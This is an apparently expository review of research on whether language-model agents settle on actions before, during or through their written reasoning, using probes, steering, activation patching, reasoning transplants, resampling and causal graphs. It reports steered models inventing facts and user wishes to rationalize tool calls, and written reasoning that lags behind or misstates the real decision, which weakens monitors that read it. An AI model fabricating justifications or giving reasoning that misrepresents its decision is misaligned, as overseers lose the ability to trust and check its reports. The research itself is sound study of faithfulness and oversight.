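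Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher first averages the activations for requests that led to a call and subtracts the average for requests that didn't. This gives a list of numbers v that points from "no call" towards "call". She then replaces the model's activations h with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative one pushes it away.

In causal-graph terms, the probe conditions on an internal state, while steering intervenes on it. A high probe score shows that the state and the action are correlated, but they would also be correlated if both depended on the request and neither caused the other. Steering attempts to carry out do(D = call), but nobody knows for certain where in the network the decision D is.

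### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the available tools can't help. The second combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with requests that a tool can solve and one with requests that no tool fits. In both sets, the probes had to predict only whether the model would call a tool.

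The researchers trained separate probes for many layers and nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. For both models on both sets of requests, the best probes scored above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning, and in three of the four cases they scored above 0.95. The scores then fell to a low point about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The choice a probe predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at the end more than 80 percent of the time, and the choice predicted at the end almost always matched what the model did.

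So the early reading differed from the final choice in as many as one case in five. In some of these cases the model may have changed its choice, and in others the early probe may have been wrong. For a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early readings agreed less often with the final ones.

The drop at 5 percent might only show that the information is stored at other tokens, even though it looks like the model is becoming less certain of its choice. Each of these probes reads the activations at a single token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that such probes did little better than chance at predicting a model's final answer from arbitrary points in its reasoning, while probes that could combine the activations of many tokens succeeded. A model can use what it computed at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to encode its choice at every token.

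### Pushing the model towards the other choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues then calculated a steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning. For each model, set of requests and direction, they steered 100 requests that they had used neither for the probes nor for the vector. At the strongest setting, the model's action changed in the following share of cases:

| Model | Requests | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
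|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(For the 49 percent, another table in the paper implies 45.)

Any large enough change to a model's activations might disrupt the model and change what it does. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated task, in which a model judges statements true or false. The activations were of similar size, but the vector changed none of the tool decisions, so the direction of the steering vector matters. The control doesn't show what that direction represents, though, because the result would be the same if the original vector meant "one of these tools fits the request".

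Steering often changed the reasoning along with the action. In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responds that it can't play music. When steered towards calling the tool, it generates reasoning that the user may want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100. In another example, the user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton and a search tool is available. Without steering, the model calls the tool at once. When steered away from calling it, the model generates reasoning about whether it also needs the state, writes almost three times as much and ends with a request for more details.

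Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the changes into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the requests where steering had produced a call. In 53 of these, the steered model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it had noticed an obstacle but disregarded it. When steering removed a call, the reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant.

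Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the model often uses its reasoning to rationalize a choice that the steering imposed. But the requests explain part of the pattern. When a model doesn't call a tool, it usually has a good reason, such as the lack of a suitable one. If steering makes it call a tool anyway, it can hardly justify the call without inventing something. Steering it away from a call requires less invention, because it can nearly always find one more detail to ask about.

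### Was it the early state that changed the action?

The researchers took the steering vector from the moment before the reasoning, but they didn't apply it only then. They added it while the model read the request and again while it generated its output. The push could therefore have reached the action by three routes:

- steering → state before the reasoning → action
- steering → reasoning → action
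- steering → action

Only the first route is evidence that the decision came before the reasoning. The second route is at least as plausible in the "Baby Shark" example. Under a constant push towards tools, the model may have written a biased argument and then followed it. If so, the reasoning would have helped cause the tool call rather than justify a decision already made.

Two patterns in the results fit this reading. First, steering Qwen3-4B worked less well when its reasoning was switched off. At the strongest setting, for instance, steering produced a call on 29 percent of the When2Call requests, compared with 62 percent when the model reasoned. If the model had settled everything before the reasoning, leaving the reasoning out shouldn't make its choice harder to change. Second, for both models, on both sets of requests and in both directions, the unsteered model had written more reasoning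 on average for the requests where steering changed the action. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, steering away from a call succeeded on requests with an average of 537 tokens of reasoning and failed on those with an average of 208. Longer reasoning gives steering more tokens to act on, but it may also be a sign that the model was less sure to begin with, so these patterns don't settle the matter.

The size of the push is another problem. By the formula for v, an α of 1 would already turn the average "no call" state into the average "call" state, but the experiments used values from 4 to 12, and from 10 to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. These values move the activations well past the states that ordinary requests produce, so the results are poor evidence of how a model would behave if it had simply decided the other way.

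Cox and colleagues had the same problem in their experiment on questions with two possible answers. They steered five small models that hadn't been trained specifically to reason, and also applied the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer. Steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers than steering in random directions, though random steering also had a sizeable effect in these models. Sometimes the steered model produced a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times its premises were correct, but its answer didn't follow from them.

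Cox and colleagues argue that in this last group the steering must have bypassed the written reasoning. That seems right, but the steering may also have bypassed the early state by acting directly on the tokens of the answer. They acknowledge this and take no position on whether they changed a commitment the model had made beforehand. They suggest switching the steering off before the answer. Isolating the early state would require switching it off sooner, before the first token of reasoning. If the action still changed, the change must have started from what the model had computed by then.

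### A choice, or a fact about the request?

Cox and colleagues also doubt that their probes found anything as specific as "my answer is A". When they translated the probes' directions into words, they got general concepts, such as "impossible" on a task about anachronisms. They think the models represent how plausible or consistent a statement is, and that this is enough to determine the answer. Such a state would meet all three requirements for a decision, even though it would be a judgement about the question.

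For tool calls, the corresponding judgement is whether one of the tools fits. The BFCL requests with a suitable tool and those without one come from different collections, which makes it especially easy for a probe to score well without detecting a decision. It could instead detect any difference in how the two collections were written.

One way to check is to test how well a classifier can predict the action from the words of the request alone. The main results of *Therefore I am. I Think* do not include this test. Mendi and Bent (2026) ran it in *Why2Speak* for a different action, in which a model follows a group conversation and chooses at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13 percent of the time, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline.

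Mendi and Bent compared a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it chooses with a direct classifier, a version given extra training to choose immediately. They probed both at the end of the prompt, and probed the reasoning version again at the end of its reasoning. They also trained a text-only classifier, whose only input is the words of the conversation.

| Version of the model | Text-only score | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe at the end of the reasoning |
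|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Chooses directly | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

For the version that reasons, the early probe did barely better than the words alone, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The direct classifier's choice was almost perfectly readable at the same position, as expected, since the next token it produces is the choice.

Mendi and Bent also probed the reasoning version a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning. The scores were still between 0.64 and 0.68, and jumped to 0.976 only at the end. That jump is hard to interpret, because by then the model may have written that it ought to speak, and a probe can detect that in the activations for the text. The earlier low scores are also uncertain, because they come from single-token probes, which Boppana and colleagues found to be unreliable in the middle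 of reasoning. The low score at the end of the prompt is stronger evidence, because the same kind of probe worked there for the direct classifier.

Another probe predicted the kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. Guessing among the five kinds would be right 20 percent of the time. The probe was right about 51 percent of the time before the reasoning and about 34 percent at the end. The model thus seems to represent its situation before it chooses what to do. In the tool-call graph, L would then be readable before D.

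Mendi and Bent got these results from short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, the early probe did somewhat better than the text-only classifier, but much worse than a probe at the end. They note that their probes show only correlations, and they did no steering.

The two papers can both be right about their own tasks. A model can often tell from the request and the list of tools whether a tool fits, but the right moment to speak depends on what a whole group has said and missed. The untrained Qwen3-8B spoke at 99 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it didn't reason first, and at 23 percent if it did. Such a model has little basis for choosing when to speak until it reasons. But *Therefore I am. I Think* doesn't establish that tool choices come early, because its high probe scores could reflect facts about the request that a model would need whether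 it chose early or late.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model commits early seems to depend largely on whether it needs the reasoning. Cox and colleagues' results for one of their models, Gemma 2 9B, show this most simply:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
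| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the reasoning improved the model's accuracy, the less its final answer could be predicted beforehand.

Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tracked the final answer in three ways as the reasoning progressed. They used a probe to read it from the activations, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they had another language model, the monitor, report whether the reasoning so far had indicated an answer.

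On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved roughly together, most closely for DeepSeek-R1, so the models seem to have used the written reasoning to reach their answers.

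Even on the easy test, some changes of mind were real. One question was what a line of Python 3 code would output. DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer for the older Python 2, then corrected itself after noting the difference between the versions. The correction appeared in its text and its activations at about the same time. Remarks such as "wait" or a sudden realization were more than twice as common, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence didn't stay high from start to finish.

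Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model commits to an answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most. Confidence usually rose abruptly. In one model's answers to mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, models often gave one or more confident answers that they later dropped. After it, the reasoning still included hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed.

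The position of the boundary varied more between models than between tasks. On sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent. A low percentage can mean that a model decides quickly or that it does a lot of checking afterwards. The figures also don't measure how often models decide before they start reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model already got right without reasoning. A forced answer is only the one the model would give if it had to stop there, and a model that would still reconsider hasn't decided in Spohn's sense, even if it is confident in its guess.

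Committing early can go along with bad reasoning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, also cut reasoning short at every tenth of its length and checked how often the model already gave its final answer. They call a model's confidence premature if it doesn't build up as the reasoning proceeds. On a test of common sense, reasoning with premature confidence contained 0.47 logical flaws on average, 2.8 times as many as other reasoning, which contained 0.17. On three harder tests, it contained only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studies a similar failure with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the right answer because the car has to be there, though the short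 distance suggests walking. The model may mention in its reasoning that the car has to be there and then ignore this in its answer.

Gai and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning makes premature confidence worse on harder problems, which seems to contradict the pattern in the other experiments. The conflict may come from their measure. In these training experiments, they checked for the correct answer at six points in the reasoning, multiplied the results by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and added them up. They treat a higher total as a sign of more premature confidence. A model that finds the right answer halfway through gets −0.9, while a model that has it from start to finish gets 0, and so does a model that never finds it. On their harder arithmetic puzzles, the model trained in the standard way succeeded only 19 percent of the time and averaged −0.018,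 and its many failures could account for most of that score.

These timing experiments all use questions with a single final answer. Scalena and colleagues say that an agent that uses tools over many steps may have no single commitment boundary. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures when such agents commit. An agent might look up an exchange rate and read the result before choosing its next step. Because it has new information at each choice, it can't have settled every call at the beginning, even if it settles each one before it starts to reason about that call.

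## Which interventions change what a language-model agent does?

If a model settles on an action halfway through its reasoning, the text it wrote may have led it to that action. Alternatively, its activations may have produced the choice and the text at the same time. Finding the commitment point doesn't tell us which of these happened, so researchers change the text or the activations and see whether the action changes too. The graph they are testing has two routes to the action:

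- request → hidden state → written reasoning → action
- hidden state → action

"Hidden state" here means the activations the network computes from the request before it writes anything. Only the first route runs through the text.

### Replacing text and replacing activations

A researcher can test whether the reasoning affects the action by replacing the model's written reasoning with other text and then letting the model act. The new text doesn't come from the hidden state, but the request is still in the model's input.

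Suppose she does this to the tool-calling agent, swapping the reasoning the model wrote for requests that need a lookup with the reasoning it wrote for requests that don't. If the model ignores the text, it still calls the tool only when needed, and its average utility stays at 0.92. If it always follows the text, it calls the tool only when it isn't needed, and its average utility falls to 0.48. If it follows the text on half the requests of each kind, its average utility is 0.7.

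Activation patching tests whether changing a particular part of the network's internal state can change the agent's choice. The researcher runs the model on two requests, a donor and a recipient. She records the donor's activations at certain layers and tokens, then writes them over the recipient's. If the recipient now takes the donor's action, the copied activations were enough to change the choice. If it doesn't, they may still matter, because the model can often recover the overwritten information from tokens she didn't change.

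Researchers have run tests of this kind on models' written reasoning since 2023. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with filler to see whether the answers depended on it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer. More recent experiments apply the same methods to agents.

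### The belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports both kinds of intervention on one agent. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It moves around a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. It then reasons and moves left, right, up or down.

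When the agent makes a bad move, it may have misjudged where it is, wanted to be somewhere other than the goal, or failed to act on what it believed and wanted. The belief-action gap is meant to measure the last kind of failure. Let b be the agent's belief about which state s it is in, g(s) the value it places on a state, and T(s, a) the state that move a leads to. If the agent makes move a, the gap is

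max E_b[g(T(s, a′))] − E_b[g(T(s, a))],

where the maximum is over all four moves a′. In the paper's invented example, the agent thinks it could be in any of nine cells. Averaged over these cells, going right is worth 2.47 and going up is worth 3.95, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes on its activations. They estimated its values from its behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that make the agent's actual moves most likely, assuming it tends to move towards states it values more.

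Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the agent move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first, so the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better after reasoning. The better fit didn't come from the probes finding a clearer picture of the grid, because on new states they identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 percent of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1 percent after it.

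The drop in the gap is hard to interpret because the estimated values predict the agent's moves poorly. In new states, they predicted 29.2 percent of its moves without reasoning and 45.2 percent with reasoning, while guessing would get 25 percent. A large gap before reasoning may mean that the agent acted against its own beliefs and values, or that the researchers estimated its values wrongly. They acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

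Asking the model about the grid gives more direct evidence that it can have information and not use it. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered in a separate run that the way was blocked. The model also answered questions at many points in its reasoning. Across 682 changes in its preferred move, the correctness of its answers changed only 14 times. Correcting a mistake about these facts was therefore seldom the reason the model changed its preferred move.

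### When the agent commits

The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model move at once, to track how the choice formed. The model gave the move it would finally make an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. The median commitment point was 49 percent of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move changed an average of six times before that point.

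In 753 of the 1,276 decisions studied, the reasoning text contained a recognizable statement of the final choice. The move the model would have made if forced to choose had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore usually learn of the choice well after it had settled.

The commitment point can only be found in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it later changed its preference 8.9 percent of the time. The earlier text may also have affected the choice even if the model stated the choice late, since it had already written hundreds of tokens about the grid by then.

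### Transplanted reasoning and a single sentence

To test the effect of the reasoning text, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had moved in a different direction, and made the model move immediately. Whether they transplanted the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move in only 5.8 percent of cases.

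The result for the shortest transplants is puzzling. In ordinary runs, the model gives its eventual move a probability of only about 0.35 at that stage, yet the same amount of text has a stronger effect on the wrong grid. The transplanted pairs may not have been typical decisions. The longer transplants don't have this problem.

In another experiment, the researchers added a short passage in which the model seems to check the grid again and conclude that its second-choice move is correct. The effect depended on how likely the model already was to make its eventual move:

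| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Model switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A similar passage that named no move changed the preference only 9.6 percent of the time, so the effect of the passage that did name one came mostly from its content. That passage stated a conclusion without giving a reason for it, and the model had to act on it immediately. The experiment therefore shows that a written conclusion can determine the move, but not that the model's arguments normally do.

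### Why editing activations did so little

The same researchers then edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, just before the forced move. They could predict from these activations how strongly the model favoured one move over the rest. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning.

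Changing the activations had much less effect than changing the text:

| Edit to the last 12 tokens | Model made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy a small part of the donor's activations | 0% |
| Copy all of the donor's activations at one layer | 20.8% |

The last figure is for the layer that worked best. To test the effect of disruption alone, the researchers also skipped a component of one layer without aiming for any particular move, and this changed the move in up to 29.2 percent of cases. So if an action changes after an edit, that isn't enough to show that the edit controlled the choice.

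These results seem to conflict with the tool-call experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues, in which steering changed up to 79 percent of choices. But the two sets of experiments differ in three ways.

The researchers counted only two options for the tool-calling models, calling a tool or not calling one, so anything that stops a model from making one choice produces the other. The grid agent has four moves, so an edit can disrupt its choice without producing the intended move.

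The edits also differed in extent. Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector throughout the request and the output. The grid-world researchers edited activations at no more than 12 tokens, while the median reasoning was 1,480 tokens long. The model could still use the unedited activations to get information about the grid and nearly all of its own reasoning.

Finally, the steering in the tool-call experiments may have worked by changing the written reasoning, and the transplants show that text can have a large effect. The grid-world edits came after the reasoning was complete, so they couldn't have changed it. A fair comparison would steer the grid agent while it reasons.

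The failed edits also show why a property that researchers can read from activations may not help them control the action. The prediction was about how decided the model was, not which move it favoured. Even if researchers could read the favoured move perfectly, they could be reading a side effect of the decision, and editing that would not change the decision. The researchers conclude only that their particular edits didn't work. They had no direction known to control this model, so they couldn't use one to check their method.

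### Does the action depend on what the reasoning says?

An agent's action might depend on whether it wrote some reasoning first, but not on the content of that reasoning. Writing more tokens gives a network more computation before it acts, whatever their content. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated the effect of this extra computation from the effect of the content. They used an agent that has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. At the start, the agent sees which files are locked. Later, it receives messages that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which it can still see.

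Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason, and in 1.4 to 2.3 percent when it reasoned at each step. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length, or with reasoning written for another history, did not give the same benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning for a history that differed in the state of one lock, the agent acted on that reasoning rather than on its actual history.

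Even an accurate table of the locks and file locations didn't work as well as the agent's own reasoning. So the agent seems to use its reasoning to get from the facts to a suitable command, not just to put the facts in the prompt. This fits the finding that the grid agent could report a wall and still walk into it.

An agent's reasoning from earlier steps can cause mistakes later. In one test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message that the lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning again, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its old note and in 10 if it couldn't. When it could both see the note and reason again, it still moved the file in 21 cases. A causal graph of this agent therefore needs an arrow from the reasoning at one step to the action at a later step.

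A study of robots got a different result. *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports tests on DeepThinkVLA, a system that writes reasoning and then controls a robot. (*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) uses the term "action chunk" for a short series of movements that the system issues together.) The researchers compared the robot's gripper commands with those in the original run:

| Change to the reasoning | Action chunks with a different gripper command |
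|---|---|
| Remove it | 18.6% |
| Replace it with gibberish | 22.2% |
| Reverse the choice of action it states | 18.8% |

The robot's movements therefore depended on the text. But reversing the stated choice had no more effect than deleting the reasoning, and didn't shift the gripper in the direction the new text indicated. Without the gibberish comparison, the 18.8 percent could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the robot was following its reasoning.

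### When the reasoning already contains the decision

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect in a driving system. The researchers, who work for the carmaker Li Auto, used a model that receives a camera image, writes its reasoning and then issues a navigation command, such as turning right towards a car park's exit. The model normally scored 72.14 percent on F1, a measure of how well its commands match the correct ones. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with a fixed, unrelated piece, it scored 11.84 percent. When they kept its own description of the scene but randomly inverted the directions in it, it scored 16.80 percent.

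The format of the reasoning helps explain the collapse. In the training data, the reasoning ends with a line headed "Decision", which might give the car's next move as a right turn, and the model then only has to repeat this as a command. Changing the directions in that line is close to intervening on the decision itself, so the experiment can't show whether the description and analysis before the line would have led the model to the same choice.

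In the same study's second task, the model has to plot a path to a target such as a parked car. The reasoning may include directions to slow down and steer right, but it doesn't contain the coordinates of the path. The unrelated reasoning raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and the inverted directions raised it to 1.88. The damage was far smaller than on the first task because the model couldn't copy its answer from the reasoning, although Lin and colleagues call the damage on the two tasks comparable.

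They also trained a model to give its command before its explanation, so that the explanation couldn't affect the command. It scored 74.50 percent, compared with 73.49 percent for a model trained without any reasoning and 72.14 percent for one that reasons first. These models were trained differently, so something other than the order could have caused the differences. A single model trained on both orders provides a better comparison. It scored 71.71 percent when it reasoned first and 74.04 percent when it decided first.

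Written reasoning did help a version with less driving training, which scored 68.89 percent with reasoning and 63.73 percent without it. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the text to supply what they can't yet infer from the image, while stronger ones are more likely to be misled by it. The driving data are private, so other researchers can't check the exact figures.

Training can also change how strongly a model follows its reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The researchers gave the model a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action in each pair. The original model chose that action 81.75 percent of the time, compared with 28.25 percent after it was trained to judge actions. The strength of reasoning's effect on action therefore has to be measured again after each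 round of training.

### When models recover from altered reasoning

In most of these experiments, the model had to act immediately after the researchers changed its reasoning. An agent that can keep reasoning may detect that something is wrong. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested this on nine open models with mathematics, science and logic problems. The researchers changed the reasoning at one of five points and had the model finish from there eight times for each change. They counted a model as having recovered if it got the right answer at least five times.

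The changes to the models' reasoning included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an argument about something else. Most models recovered nearly every time. They were more likely to fail if the change came early, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The strongest models still gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

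Recovery usually began with a remark such as "Wait". Paraphrasing the reasoning so far did the most consistent damage, although it kept the meaning. The paraphrase removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, writing less and making more mistakes. So an intervention on the wording alone can change the result.

Recovering from a paragraph of Wikipedia text made the reasoning at least 50 percent longer, on average, in each of the nine models.

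The models had an advantage in these tests because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all of the models had solved before. Most changes also affected a single step and left the earlier, correct steps in place. The grid agent had neither advantage when it received reasoning from another decision. The biggest difference, though, is that the grid agent couldn't continue reasoning after the insertion. The inserted sentence changed the move the agent would have made at that moment, but we don't know how often it would have changed the move the agent made after reasoning further.

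### Which sentences matter most?

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same choice between forcing an answer and letting the model continue affects which sentences look important. The study used 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time.

The first test forced the model to answer before and after each sentence of its reasoning and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But a model that has just written a good plan still can't give the answer until it does the calculation, so the measure credits the calculation even if the plan had already made that calculation inevitable.

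In their other method, the model continues to a final answer. For each sentence S, they ran the model 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before S, where it could write something else. They then compared the final answers from the two sets, using only the runs in the second set where the replacement sentence meant something different from S. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back, affected the final answer more than calculations did.

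In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first calculated 20, using four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A sentence that proposes checking the first digit could change the final answer, even though it contains no calculation.

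In resampling, the model also writes the alternative sentence itself, so the new text is something it might have written. Many other interventions, such as inserting a Wikipedia passage into the middle of a proof or pushing an activation far beyond its usual range, put the model in a state it would hardly ever reach by itself. Its response may then be weak evidence of how it normally chooses.

Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with those of a more artificial method, which blocked all later tokens from attending to a given sentence. The results of the two methods were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 pieces of reasoning, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Part of this difference is expected, because blocking a sentence measures only its direct effect on later ones, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

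Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, argue that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, because the text up to any sentence could continue in many ways. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* estimates that this takes hundreds of runs per prompt and proposes using probes to predict which sentences are important. Such a probe could save time, but it only detects a correlation, so it would have to be checked against resampling for each new kind of task. Resampling is even harder for agents, because each run may involve real tool calls.

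### Reasoning without text

Some experimental models reason in their activations instead of in text. They feed their final activations back into themselves as the next input, rather than turning them into a word, and produce text only when they answer. This latent reasoning has no text to replace, so researchers have to intervene on the activations.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, treat latent reasoning as a structural causal model. Each of six steps, H₁ to H₆, is a function of the request, the earlier steps and a background factor, and the answer is a function of the request and all six steps. They intervened on one step at a time, setting all its activations to zero (do(Hₜ = 0)), and counted how often the answer changed.

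Erasing a step mostly changed the answers to common-sense questions less than 10 percent of the time. On arithmetic problems, several models changed their answers 10 to 20 percent of the time or more, and the middle steps often mattered most. The steps may still be important despite these low figures. When Li and colleagues traced how changing one step affected later ones, they found that its influence often skipped the steps in between. If the second step directly affects the sixth, erasing the fourth doesn't block that effect. In models that wrote out their reasoning, by contrast, each step mainly influenced the next.

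Li and colleagues also found that a model's output can favour one answer early on, while its hidden states still represent several. Forcing an answer at that point would make the model seem to have decided before its hidden states had settled. This is another reason for caution about commitment points found by forcing an answer, although written reasoning may work differently.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared transplants of latent steps with transplants of written reasoning. Moving a whole sequence of latent steps from one problem to another changed the answer 2.5 percent of the time, while moving written reasoning changed it 95 percent of the time. They still conclude that latent steps carry a transferable plan, because transplanting them shifted the model towards the answer to the problem the steps came from in 48.3 percent of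 cases, compared with 30 percent for written reasoning. But 48.3 percent is less than half, and removing every latent step changed only 10.7 percent of answers. The simplest explanation is that these models get most of their answers directly from the problem.

Small edits aimed at a particular answer did better, changing 21.5 to 24.1 percent of answers. But to make the most effective edit, the researchers had to know the correct answer and calculate which change would make that answer more likely. These results show that some change to the latent steps can alter the answer, but not that the model normally makes that change to reach its answer.

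Both studies of latent reasoning used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and in the grid-world and tool-call experiments, researchers edited the activations of models with up to about 20 billion. Size may well matter, since stronger models changed their answers less often when Li and colleagues erased a step, and larger ones recovered more reliably in the tests by von Recum and colleagues. A single altered sentence or step might therefore have less effect on the most capable agents. Outside researchers can't test this by patching closed models, because patching requires access to the weights. They can more easily test the effect of text, if the company running the model lets them see and replace its reasoning.

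## How does a causal model explain why an agent acted as it did?

An engineer who asks why her agent called its tool may want to know which facts its choices depend on, what caused this particular call, or what the agent was trying to achieve. A causal model can help answer all three questions, but each needs its own calculation.

### Which facts does the choice depend on?

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways a variable can matter to a choice. A variable has value of information if the agent can do better by seeing it before choosing. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable from outside would change the choice in at least some circumstances.

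To see how these differ, we can add three variables to the tool-call example. The first is the sender, who affects whether a request needs a lookup because accountants ask about exchange rates more often than other people. The agent can't see who the sender is. The second is the greeting, which the agent sees but which affects nothing else. The third is whether the tool is down, which happens on one request in ten. The agent can't see this either. If it calls the tool when the tool is down, it loses 0.2 and still gets a hard request wrong.

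| Variable | Does the agent see it? | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the request needs a lookup | yes | yes | yes |
| Who sent the request | no | no | yes |
| Whether the tool is down | no | yes | no |
| The greeting | yes | no | no |

If the agent knew when the tool was down, it would avoid useless calls, and its average utility would rise from 0.88 to 0.888. But the agent doesn't know, so the tool's status can't explain any of its choices. The sender's identity can explain a choice, even though the agent has no use for it because it already sees whether the request needs a lookup. If a request had come from an accountant instead of a designer, it might have been about an exchange rate, and the agent would then have called the tool.

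Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone shows where value of information and response incentives are possible. Their criteria use d-separation, a standard test of whether one variable can carry information about another. It looks at every path between the two, whichever way the arrows point. A path is blocked if it passes through a variable whose value we know, unless two arrows meet head to head there. Where two arrows do meet head to head, the path is blocked unless we know that variable or something downstream of it. The criteria are:

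- A variable that isn't downstream of the decision can have value of information if and only if, once it has a link to the decision, an unblocked path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the choice and everything else the agent sees.
- A variable can have a response incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the decision after we delete the information links from all observations that fail the first test.

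The greeting fails the first test because its only path to the utility node runs through the agent's choice. We therefore delete its link, which leaves no chain of arrows from the greeting to the decision.

The criteria show only which incentives are possible, because the actual incentives also depend on the numbers. If the penalty for a call is 1.2, the best policy is to answer every request directly. The graph is unchanged, but the variable for whether a request needs a lookup no longer has value of information or a response incentive.

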